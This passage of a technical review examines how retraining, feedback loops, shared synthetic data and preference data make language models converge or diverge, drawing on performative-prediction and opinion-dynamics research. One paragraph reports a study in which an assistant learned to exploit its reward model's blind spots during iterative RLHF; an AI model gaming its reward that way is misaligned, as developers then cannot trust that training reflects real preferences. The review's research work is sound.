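Training stops after a finite number of steps, and sometimes there is no optimum for it to reach. If every rater in a stored file prefers A to B, DPO can always reduce its loss by making A more probable, and no finite reward advantage fits the data best. The result then depends on when the developer stops training. In other cases, training gets almost no signal. Fan trained Qwen3-4B on math problems by comparing the rewards of several answers to each problem. In 99.2% of these groups, all the answers received the same reward, so there was nothing to learn from comparing them. Turning off the model's thinking mode and doubling the length limit reduced the share to 60.2%. The problems, the starting model and the training budget were the same in both runs, so settings unrelated to anyone's preferences changed how much the model could learn.

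The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also matters. Fan compared the updates that two popular algorithms, PPO and GRPO, made to the last two layers of the same model. When the training answers came from close to the reference policy, the updates pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity of about 1). When they didn't, the similarity fell to between 0.11 and 0.36. Algorithms can depart from the formula partly because they estimate the penalty imperfectly. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that existing methods such as GRPO often use estimates whose gradients don't match the intended objective.

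Even a perfect optimizer may be unable to reach the distribution given by the formula because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, it may be one that no setting of the model's parameters can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that in that case, if τ is small, training drifts toward a few reliable answers. Among the distributions that the model can represent, any advantage in reward comes to outweigh closeness to the reference policy. The prediction is qualitative, but it implies that two models could lose the proportions they would keep under the formula.

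The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so feedback on one prompt changes its answers to others. Foster and colleagues analyze a simple version of this, in which the trained model is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers, called features, describing the prompt and answer, and training adjusts only the weights θ. If two models have the same features and learn the same weights, feedback multiplies their odds by the same factor, even on prompts that nobody has rated. Models with different pretraining may have different features. Suppose users consistently choose short answers without a greeting over long ones with a greeting, and one model's features mostly track length while the other's mostly track greetings. Both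 models learn to give the answers that users chose. On a new prompt with a choice between a short answer with a greeting and a long one without, the same feedback raises the first model's odds on the short answer and lowers the second's.

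## Retraining on data that the deployed model has influenced

The formula for the best distribution treats the reward as fixed, but a deployed model can change the feedback itself. If an app most prominently displays the answers it predicts people will like, those answers get more clicks, and the next model learns from those clicks. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a customer may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

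When two models serve the same public but each is retrained on data it has influenced, they no longer learn from the same data. They may still converge, depending on how strongly they influence the data and what else the data contain.

### Stable points

In this framework, each deployed model produces its own distribution of data. The developer finds the model with the lowest average loss on the current data, deploys it, collects new data and repeats. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

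A simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how retraining can make two models' predictions converge. A model predicts the probability that users will click on a video. If it predicts 50%, the click rate is 60%, and each extra point in the prediction adds 0.35 points to the rate. A model that starts at 90% gets a click rate of 74%, so after retraining it predicts 74%. A model that starts at 50% moves to 60%. The gap between them falls from 40 points to 14, then to about 5 after a second retraining, and both models approach the only stable prediction, 65.4%.

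For models with many parameters, the outcome depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the most that the data distribution can shift when the parameters change by one unit. Strong convexity measures how steeply the loss must curve upward around its minimum, which limits how far the minimum moves when the data change. Smoothness limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, including when the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between the parameters of any two models by at most

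$$\rho=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{smoothness}}{\text{strong convexity}}.$$

If sensitivity is below the ratio of strong convexity to smoothness, ρ is less than 1, so there is exactly one stable point and retraining converges to it from any start. In the video example, ρ is 0.35. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) showed that this rate can't be improved in general, because in some problems the distance shrinks that slowly.

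Models that converge on a stable point haven't necessarily found the best prediction. In the video example, a model that always predicted 83% would have a lower average squared error than the stable one, because its prediction would raise the click rate to 72% and make clicks less uncertain.

### When the model's influence is strong

If ρ is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise. No prediction is stable, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Models that start at 0.6 and 0.7 both predict 0 after one round and remain identical as they alternate, while models that start at 0.4 and 0.6 move to 1 and 0 and then exchange values every round.

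There can also be several stable points. Suppose that predicting a popularity of $p$, between 0 and 1, leads to an actual popularity of $3p^2-2p^3$. Predictions of 0, 0.5 and 1 all come true, and ρ is 1.5. A model that starts at 0.6 moves toward 1 through 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80, while one that starts at 0.4 moves toward 0 through 0.35, 0.28 and 0.20. After five rounds, the gap between them has grown from 0.2 to 0.94, although users respond to both models by the same rule. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because retraining a stable model on the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

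Generative models retrained only on the outputs users choose can have many stable points. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proved that, when preferences are fixed, such a model is stable exactly when users equally like all the answers it still gives. A model that splits 80–20 between two equally good answers is therefore stable, as is one that splits 20–80. Even a model that always gives the same bad answer is stable, because users never have an alternative to choose.

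Wei and colleagues also let users' preferences drift toward what the model produced. In an image experiment, the share of airplanes in the output rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes, and the model moved toward cats when users initially preferred cats. When 90% of the training images came from a fixed, balanced set, the image categories stayed close to equal shares in both runs. These runs varied users' initial preferences but not the starting model. The accompanying theorem allows both to vary and guarantees a single end point if enough of the data is fixed. If a reward advantage of 1 makes users about 2.7 times as likely to choose an answer, the proof requires more than 99.7% of the data to be fixed, though the experiment suggests that much less can be enough.

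Weak influence may be uncommon. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". If doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff, a tiny change in a prediction can change the treatment and the outcome. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which there is probably no efficient algorithm.

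Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the developer choose at random among several models. If the loss is convex, they can always find a mixture that is approximately stable on average, however strong the influence. But this doesn't ensure that two developers agree. A single stable model also counts as a stable mixture, so in the popularity example one developer could still settle at 0 and another at 1.

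### Hardt's stable signal

Strongly influenced data can still lead different models to the same point if the data also contain something that no model influences. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, calls this a stable signal. When a platform predicts how long people will watch a video, for instance, its prediction affects how prominently it displays the video, but the video's quality also matters. If the deployed model predicts $f_t(x)$ for item $x$, the average outcome is

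$$\alpha f^*(x)+\beta f_t(x),$$

where $f^*$ is the stable signal, α is its strength and β is the strength of the model's influence. The developer minimizes the squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction. For an item whose average outcome is $m$, the best prediction is $m/(1+\delta)$, so the next model is

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Deployment may also change how often each item appears. This doesn't affect the result, because the best prediction for one item doesn't depend on the others.

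If a second model $g$ starts elsewhere and follows the same rule, the signal cancels when one update is subtracted from the other:

$$f_{t+1}-g_{t+1}=\frac{\beta}{1+\delta}\,(f_t-g_t).$$

Hardt proves a more general result, in which the signal and the model's influence can vary between items and between rounds. If the size of β divided by 1+δ never exceeds some $q$ below 1, then

$$\|f_t-g_t\|\le q^t\,\|f_0-g_0\|,$$

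where the double bars denote the root-mean-square difference over a fixed reference population of items. The bound holds even if the signal never stops changing. The two models then approach each other while both keep moving.

With β = 3 and no penalty, the distance between two models triples every round. Setting δ to 5 makes $q$ equal to 0.5, so the distance halves instead. For any positive β, the distance shrinks if δ is greater than β − 1. Developers usually add such a penalty, called regularization, to help a model generalize to new data. Here it shrinks each model's predictions before they influence the next round.

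The penalty also changes where the models end up. With constant α and β, they converge to

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,f^*.$$

With α = 1 and β = 3, this is a third of the signal if δ = 5 and a sixth if δ = 8. Two developers with these penalties would predict different watch times but rank the videos in the same order.

Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. But in Hardt's model, the original equilibrium is not always worth keeping. With β = 3 and no penalty, the only stable point is $-f^*/2$, which ranks the videos in reverse order.

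But even the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the model influences every item equally. Suppose one video contributes a signal of 2 and the model has no influence on its watch time (β = 0), while another contributes a signal of 1 and has β = 5. With a penalty of δ = 6, the predictions settle at 0.29 and 0.50, which is the wrong order. With δ = 20, they settle at 0.095 and 0.063, which is the right order. Two developers could therefore reach opposite rankings just because they chose different penalties.

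A developer who needs only a ranking can rescale the model after each round so that its predictions always have the same overall size. One can picture the predictions as an arrow with one coordinate per item. Retraining adds an arrow of length α in the signal's direction to an arrow of length β in the model's current direction, so the sum points closer to the signal. Rescaling stops the model's influence from building up. If $\varphi_t$ is the angle between the model and the signal, Hardt proves that

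$$\tan\frac{\varphi_t}{2}\le\left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^t\tan\frac{\varphi_0}{2}$$

for any constant positive influence, unless the model starts in exactly the opposite direction. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, a model that starts at a right angle to the signal comes within about 11 degrees of it after 22 rounds. Because rescaling discards the size of the predictions every time, the model learns how the videos compare but not how many minutes people will watch.

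### A language model trained partly on its own output

Hardt applies the same idea to language models. Suppose that a fraction λ of each round's training data comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source, such as text written by people. If training reproduces the distribution of its data exactly, the next model's probabilities for the next token are

$$P_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)P^*+\lambda P_t,$$

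where $P^*$ gives the probabilities in the fixed source. A second model with the same source and the same λ follows the same rule, so the difference between them after $t$ rounds is $\lambda^t$ times the initial difference. With λ = 0.9 and answers of a single token, an output gap of 0.6 falls to 0.54 after one round and to 0.06 after 22. At Cursor's fastest pace of one update every five hours, 22 rounds would take less than five days. A developer who retrains twice a year would need 11 years.

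This assumes that developers discard the old data each round. They usually keep it, and the difference then shrinks much more slowly. If every round adds the same amount of data, and a fraction $s$ of each addition is fresh, the difference after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $t^{-s}$.

| Fresh share of new data | Rounds for a tenfold cut, old data discarded | Rounds for a tenfold cut, all data kept |
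|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | about 100 |
| 10% | 22 | about 10 billion |
| 1% | 230 | about $10^{100}$ |

The figures for kept data are order-of-magnitude estimates, and they rise with the size of the initial collection. The difference shrinks slowly because each addition is a smaller part of the total than the one before, and the model's own output keeps reproducing what the collection already contains. With a fresh share of 10%, the collection has to grow about ten-billion-fold to cut the difference tenfold, so adding more data per round doesn't solve the problem. Discarding old model output while keeping the initial collection and all the fresh data would help much more, because the difference would then fall roughly as $1/t$.

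Including old data can stabilize retraining when the model's influence is strong. Using a framework related to Perdomo and colleagues', Khorsandi and colleagues proved that training on the average of the last two rounds' data raises the threshold for convergence from 1 to about 1.15.

When developers discard old data, the fresh share can vary from round to round, and the initial difference still disappears if the shares add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite and half of the initial difference never disappears.

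Without fresh data, a model would stay unchanged if retraining reproduced its distribution of answers exactly, but real training uses a finite sample. An answer that a model gives once in 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If it is absent, a model that reproduces the sample exactly will never give it again. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the loss of important parts of the original distribution. Sampling can also make identical models diverge. If two copies of a model that gives answers A and B equally often were retrained separately, they would drift at random until each gave only one answer, and half the time those answers would differ. Fresh data can restore answers that a model has lost.

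### What the convergence result assumes

The difference is multiplied by λ each round only if training finds the best possible model for that round's data (exact minimization). If λ = 0.9 and each round of training covers only a tenth of the distance to that model, the difference shrinks by 1% per round instead of 10%, and takes 230 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size. Perdomo and colleagues also proved convergence for training in small steps, as did Hardt, but under conditions on the loss that large neural networks don't generally meet.

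Limited data also stop the gap from closing completely. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* that sampling errors in one round carry over into later ones, and that ignoring this can make estimates look much more certain than they are. Suppose two developers each use 1,000 examples of a question per round, with λ = 0.9 and a fixed source that is evenly split between two answers. The difference between their models' probabilities will keep varying at random, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

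The training data must also keep covering every context. If neither the fixed source nor the models' own output contains some kind of prompt, the data don't determine how to answer it, and each model may keep the answer it learned in pretraining. This is a serious restriction for language models, since no collection of feedback covers every prompt.

In RLHF, the reward model can introduce further errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studied training in which developers repeatedly update the reward model on the assistant's answers. The assistant learned to exploit the reward model's blind spots, and feedback on those answers reinforced the same errors. Two assistants whose reward models have different blind spots might therefore reinforce different errors.

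Hardt's results also assume that each model influences only its own data. Piliouras and Yu (2022) showed in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that when several learners predict the same outcome, their behavior can become chaotic if they update too quickly.

### Different signals, different end points

The signal cancels in the comparison between two models only if both receive the same signal. If their sources are fixed but different, each model converges to its own source, so the final gap between the models equals the gap between the sources, wherever the models began. Suppose two identical models train with λ = 0.9, and answer A makes up 70% of one model's source and 40% of the other's. After 22 rounds, the gap between their outputs has grown from zero to 0.27, and it approaches 0.3 with further rounds. This could happen to companies that mix in different private documents or receive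 feedback from separate audiences.

The model's influence can enlarge a difference between signals. In Hardt's prediction model, two developers with signals $f^*$ and $g^*$ end up

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,(f^*-g^*)$$

apart. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and no penalty, that is twice the difference between the signals.

In preference training, a model's own reference policy can act as a separate signal. At the optimum, the trained model's log-odds on answer A equal the reference policy's log-odds plus A's reward advantage divided by τ. Suppose users come to like whichever answer they see more often, so that this added term equals half of the deployed model's log-odds. If each developer keeps its own base model as the reference, retraining eventually doubles each model's log-odds. Models that start with 80% and 20% probabilities of answering A end at 94% and 6%, so the gap between them grows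 from 0.6 to 0.88. If both developers instead use the same reference policy, the models converge. The first model's odds on A fall from 16 times the second's to 4 times after one round and twice after two.

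## Models and users that influence one another

In the cases so far, each deployed model influences only its own training data. But text from one company's model can enter another company's training data, and people who use a model may change how they write or what they believe. Long before language models existed, researchers studied similar networks of people, asking whether those who keep adjusting to one another's opinions end up agreeing.

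### Averaging opinions

The simplest model comes from the social psychologist John French, and the statistician Morris DeGroot later generalized it. In every round, each agent $i$ replaces its opinion $x_i$ with a weighted average of everyone's opinions:

$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how much agent $i$ relies on agent $j$, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

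Suppose two models give answer A 80% and 20% of the time, and after each round a model's new rate is 0.7 times its own previous rate plus 0.3 times the other's. After one round the rates are 62% and 38%. Each round keeps 0.7 − 0.3 = 40% of the gap, so the gap falls from 60 percentage points to 24 and then to about 10, and both rates approach 50%.

In a larger network, agreement depends on who influences whom. As *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) explains, if all agents give themselves some weight, they reach agreement from any starting opinions exactly when at least one agent influences all the others, directly or through a chain. If agents give themselves no weight, they may never settle, as when two agents with different opinions each adopt the other's at every step and keep swapping forever.

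The network also determines what they agree on. If three agents stand in a row and each averages its own opinion equally with those of its neighbors, the middle agent's starting opinion makes up 3/7 of the final one, and the others' make up 2/7 each. If only one agent never changes its opinion, and it influences everyone, the others eventually come to share that opinion. If two agents never change their opinions and disagree, consensus is impossible, and an agent that gives both the same weight ends up halfway between them.

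### Returning to the starting point

Averaging produces agreement so easily that the psychologist Robert Abelson wondered "what on earth one must assume" to explain lasting divisions. In the 1990s, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed a model in which agents also keep returning to their original opinions. If the original opinion has weight $a$, the rule becomes

$$x_i(t+1)=(1-a)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+a\,x_i(0).$$

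With $a=0.2$ and the same weights as before, each new gap is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of the current gap plus 20% of the original one. The gap settles at 0.2/(1 − 0.32), or about 29%, of its original size, which leaves the two models at 59% and 41%. Even with $a=0.02$, about 3% of the original gap remains permanently.

Developers can create this kind of anchor by restarting every round of training from the same base model or by always mixing in the same private documents.

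### Ignoring distant opinions

Opinions can also stay apart because people dismiss views that are too far from their own. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, studied when such groups reach consensus and when they split. In their best-known model, each agent averages all opinions within a fixed distance $d$ of its own and ignores the rest. Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues had already proposed a version in which agents interact in pairs. As *Opinion Dynamics with Highly Oscillating Opinions* (2025) describes it, an agent moves a fraction μ of the way toward another's opinion only if the two differ by less than a threshold ε.

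If the 80% and 20% models follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule with $d=0.5$, neither ever affects the other. Models with intermediate opinions can link them indirectly, but the link may break. Suppose six models start at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, with $d=0.2$. Each model is initially just close enough to its neighbors to learn from them. The outer models move inward first, then draw the inner ones away from the middle. After six rounds, three models are at about 33% and three at about 67%, too far apart to influence one another.

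*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) gives a proof that this process stops after finitely many rounds. When opinions are single numbers, groups separated by more than $d$ can never merge, because the members nearest the gap can only move toward their own groups. Separate groups can merge if opinions have several dimensions, since members who compromise with one another may move within range of someone in another group.

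Broader tolerance doesn't always produce fewer groups. In the tutorial's simulation of 100 agents with opinions between 0 and 1, seven groups remained at $d=0.05$ but eight at $d=0.06$. At $d=0.25$, all the agents reached agreement. For the pairwise model, *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann* reports that the threshold for complete consensus is ε = 1/2 for any network.

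Ordinary training has no such limit, because a model learns from whatever text its developers include. A developer could introduce one by filtering out text to which the current model assigns very low probability.

### Influence within a conversation

Language models can follow some of these rules when they talk to one another. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) compared agents' opinions in simulated dialogues with those predicted by the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen rules. DeepSeek V3 agents followed the DeGroot rule almost perfectly, while Mistral Large agents had the worst fit to both rules.

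The agents' parameters don't change, so this is not retraining. One agent's messages affect another only while they are in its input, and a new conversation starts with the original model. The fitted weights may not apply to other groups. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) warns that fitting them for one network mixes up the agents' own tendencies with that network's structure.

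### Networks of models that share training data

One model has a lasting effect on another only if its output enters the other's training data. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) develops a theory of this for any number of models. Each model trains on real data from its own fixed source and $m$ times as much synthetic data. Model $i$ takes a fraction $w_{ij}$ of its synthetic data from model $j$, so its weights add up to 1, as in DeGroot's model.

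If every model reproduces its training mixture exactly, the models follow the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with the real data as the anchor. For example, suppose two models each draw 70% of their synthetic data from themselves and 30% from the other. If $m=4$, real data make up a fifth of each mixture, and the final gap between the models is again 29% of the gap between their real sources. If both have the same real source, no gap remains.

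Wei, Zhang and Zhang define diversity as the variance of the models' average outputs, represented as points in a common feature space. When influence is symmetric, $m$ is the same for all models, and each reproduces its mixture's average, the final diversity is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1+m\mu)^2}$$

times the diversity of their real data. Here μ is the network's algebraic connectivity, which is low when only weak links join its parts.

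For example, suppose four models form two pairs, and each model takes half of its synthetic data from itself, 49% from its partner and 1% from the other pair. With $m=4$, about 20% of the original gap between partners remains, compared with 93% of the gap between the pairs. A group of companies that mostly learned from one another could therefore become alike while staying very different from another group.

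The models also have to settle into an equilibrium. Each has an amplification factor, which measures how strongly its retraining magnifies a small change in the synthetic data. Multiplying each row of weights by that model's factor gives a matrix. If every eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1 in absolute value, a small disturbance dies out and the models return to their equilibrium. This always happens if every factor is below 1. A more stable model can also offset a less stable one. For example, if two models train only on each other's output and have factors of 1.5 and 0.5, a disturbance that passes through both shrinks to 75% of its size. However, the theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists and covers only models that start near it, so it doesn't imply that models with very different pretraining reach the same one.

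Wei, Zhang and Zhang tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. They used four image generators of different designs. One had real images from all ten categories, and the other three had images from only two or three each. More synthetic data and denser connections generally made the outputs more alike. Models retrained in isolation didn't follow this pattern, because their differences came from deteriorating quality. Diversity followed a similar pattern in tests on artificial data from eight Gaussian clusters. Shorter loops between models sometimes made training less stable in those tests, but could reduce the loss of quality in the image tests.

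### Language models trained on each other's text

In a related experiment, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (*What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, 2025) fine-tuned three copies of Meta's small base language model OPT-350m, two on different collections of science questions and one on grade-school math. They then trained the copies for 15 generations on mixtures of their original data and text that all three had generated.

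Without the generated text, each model did worse on the others' tasks. When generated text made up half of the mixture, the models' losses on each task became nearly the same. In one case, a model's loss on another's task fell from around 3 to around 2, matching the model that had trained on that task directly. Sharing text made the models more alike by passing on useful information, although no model saw another's private data. But models with equal losses can still give different answers, and because all three started from the same base model, the experiment can't show whether differences from pretraining would disappear.

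In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) used differently pretrained models: eight open base models from six organizations, with one to three billion parameters each. In every generation, all eight wrote continuations of short prompts. Liu and Han mixed these into a pool of 2,100 texts and fine-tuned every model on the whole pool, starting again from its base weights. The share of the pool written by Microsoft's Phi-2 ranged from 12.5%, an equal share, to 90%.

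All eight models drifted together toward a strange style with few function words such as "the" and "of". With equal shares, these words fell from 211 to 78 per thousand in five generations. DeGroot's model can't explain this drift, because averaging never takes opinions outside their original range. The model would also predict that a larger share for Phi-2 brings the others closer to it, which did not happen at any share.

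Liu and Han traced the drift to the settings that all the models used when generating text. The settings penalized repeated words, and writers repeat function words most. Without the penalties, the models used more function words in each generation instead of fewer. Models can therefore change in the same way because their developers use similar settings, even if no model is copying another.

Phi-2 mainly affected the speed of the drift. When it produced 90% of the pool, it barely drifted itself and kept supplying text that resembled the early generations. After five generations, the group was about two and a half generations behind where it would have been with equal shares. With half the pool, Phi-2 slowed the group less, and Qwen3-1.7B didn't slow it at all.

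Whether the eight models converged depends on how one measures their text. With equal shares, the average distance between them fell by about four fifths when measured with one text encoder and hardly changed when measured with another. Liu and Han note that restarting from the base weights prevents a supplier's influence from building up in the models, whereas Vu and colleagues continued from each model's previous weights. Liu and Han therefore suggest that models converge on a dominant model only if its influence can accumulate.

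### Users who adapt to a model

People can pass a model's habits on as well, if they adopt its style and later models train on what they write. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modeled this loop. Each author has a preferred writing style $r_i$, and $q_i$ is the style of the model that the author uses. In every round, the author moves part of the way toward

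$$(1-c)\,r_i+c\,q_i,$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the author conforms to the model. The model keeps part of its old style and learns the rest from authors' texts.

If all authors use one shared model and have the same $c$ below 1, the final gap between any two authors is $1-c$ times the gap between their preferences. Retraining the shared model on authors' texts changes the common style but not these gaps.

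With personalized models, the outcome depends on ρ, the fraction of each model's feedback that comes from its own user instead of the whole population. The gap between two authors then settles at

$$\frac{1-c}{1-\rho c}$$

times the gap between their preferences, and the gap between their models at ρ times that. The table shows the results for $c=0.8$, as fractions of the original gap in preferences.

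| Feedback from the model's own user (ρ) | Gap between authors | Gap between their models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

These results don't depend on the models' starting styles. As long as authors keep some preference of their own, that preference acts as a stable signal, and the models' original differences eventually disappear. Two shared models with separate but similar groups of users would therefore converge.

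If users conform completely ($c=1$), the gap between the models can persist. Suppose that in every round users move halfway toward their model's style, and the model then moves halfway toward theirs. The final style is two thirds the model's original style and one third the users'. Two models that start 0.6 apart, each with its own sample of the same public, end 0.4 apart, as do their users, who started out alike. With $c=0.95$ the gap disappears, but each tenfold reduction takes about 136 rounds. Users who switch between the models could speed this up by carrying one model's style to the other.

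Thejaswi and colleagues also let authors choose how much to conform. In their game, writing like the model makes authors clearer but somewhat less distinctive. Authors tend to conform more than is best for the group, because one author's distinctive style also makes other authors easier to tell apart. All these results come from theory and simulation, and nobody has yet measured $c$ or ρ for real users.

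### Lock-in

There is evidence for at least half of this loop, the influence of models on users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which language models shifted people's opinions through writing suggestions, search results and conversations. Thejaswi and colleagues cite others in which people who used AI assistance wrote more like one another. But these experiments don't show that later models learn the changed opinions and reinforce them.

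Qiu and colleagues modeled how users and a shared AI could influence one another. In their model, users repeatedly make noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and tell the AI what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it includes what they said earlier, so they count the same measurements repeatedly.

If users and the AI give each other little weight, the repetitions fade and everyone finds the truth. If they trust each other more, their confidence grows so fast that early errors outweigh all later measurements. With $n$ users, the change happens at

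$$n\,a\,b=1,$$

where $a$ is the weight the AI gives each user's belief and $b$ the weight each user gives the AI's. For 100 users, $a$ and $b$ need only exceed 0.1. When Qiu and colleagues set the product to 0.9, their simulations approached the truth, but at 1.1 all 15 settled on false values.

Above the threshold, two models with separate users would almost certainly settle on different false values, even if the models started out identical and both groups of users measured the same quantity. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But by their formula, a single user and an AI lock in only if $ab$ exceeds 1, which requires at least one of them to trust the other more than itself. In large groups, people may give less weight to the AI's summary, and they can also check facts elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues leave open how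 strongly these effects counteract the loop.

They also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents who discussed four controversial topics with an AI authority, which received and summarized all the agents' beliefs. On every topic, the agents ended up close to one extreme. On one topic, their average view started near the middle and would have stayed there under equal averaging, so the language model itself probably contributed to the shift. Since both the agents and the authority were GPT-4.1 nano, the result is weak evidence of how people would respond.

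To find evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of conversations that more than 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over the year, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. After each of the three version updates they could study, the trend turned downward. When they followed the most active users individually, they found declines on all six of their measures, but only two were statistically significant.

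This fits a feedback loop but is weak evidence for one. Something else may have changed when the model versions did, and people can write about fewer concepts without adopting the model's views. Qiu and colleagues propose randomized experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

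## Experiments that give different base models the same preference data

Training on a stored set of preference comparisons avoids these feedback loops. If researchers train several models on the same set with the same settings, any remaining difference comes from the starting models or from chance in training. Most of these experiments start from instruction-tuned models, so they can't fully separate the effects of pretraining from those of the developer's tuning.

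### Ten public reward models

Christian and colleagues first examined ten leading downloadable reward models, six based on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. The researchers used exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work using this method, a Gemma-based model ranked versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one ranked versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

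To see whether this was a general pattern, they took psychologists' lists of words for agency (pursuing individual goals) and communion (relationships with others). They compared how the ten models ranked these words as answers to 54 versions of the question. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" and "skills" higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words such as "love" and "friends" lower. The pattern reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

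In both families, communion words outnumbered agency words on average, but by more in Gemma-based models. The ten highest-scoring tokens of a Gemma-based model included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model.

This comparison alone can't show that the starting model is responsible. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones had three to eight billion, and their developers didn't all use the same data. But Christian and colleagues found the same pattern before any reward training, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Llama gave relatively more probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words.

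They also worked out which reward would turn one model into the other. By the formula for the best distribution, this reward is τ times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each answer, plus a constant. They gave more weight to answers that at least one of the models was likely to give. With this weighting, "Freedom" scored higher on the Llama side than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The difference generally grew with model size, so there is no reason to assume that larger models start out more alike.

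Reward models also tend to favor text from their own starting model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) had reward models rank answers that eight language models wrote to 977 prompts. Reward models built from Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked their own family's answers higher than the other reward models did. The preference was slight but statistically significant, and it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Pretraining can't explain all of it, because Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model. Still, if two companies build reward models from their own assistants, each reward model may slightly favor what its company's assistant already writes.

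What a reward model learns depends on its preference data as well as its starting model. Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models could spot answers that missed the question. Switching the preference data from the Tulu collection to Skywork raised accuracy from 71–76% to 83–94% for reward models built from three different starting models. The starting model mattered more in mathematics. With both collections combined, a reward model built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct reached 71.6%, and one built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 61.7%. These are the best results from several training settings, so they isolate the starting model's effect less strictly than a controlled run would.

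### The same comparisons, different starting models

Christian and colleagues did their own training runs with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 IT 2B, going through the data twice. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The datasets were Skywork, with about 77,000 pairs of answers, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a larger collection, Unified Feedback.

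On Skywork, the two models' scores moved toward each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". The gap between the models narrowed over the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, then stayed about the same.

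| Starting models | Preference data | Gap between agency and communion rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | Skywork, 77,000 pairs | Narrows early, then stops narrowing |
| Llama and Gemma | Unified Feedback, 106,000 pairs | Largely disappears |
| Qwen and either of the others | Unified Feedback, 106,000 pairs | Remains |
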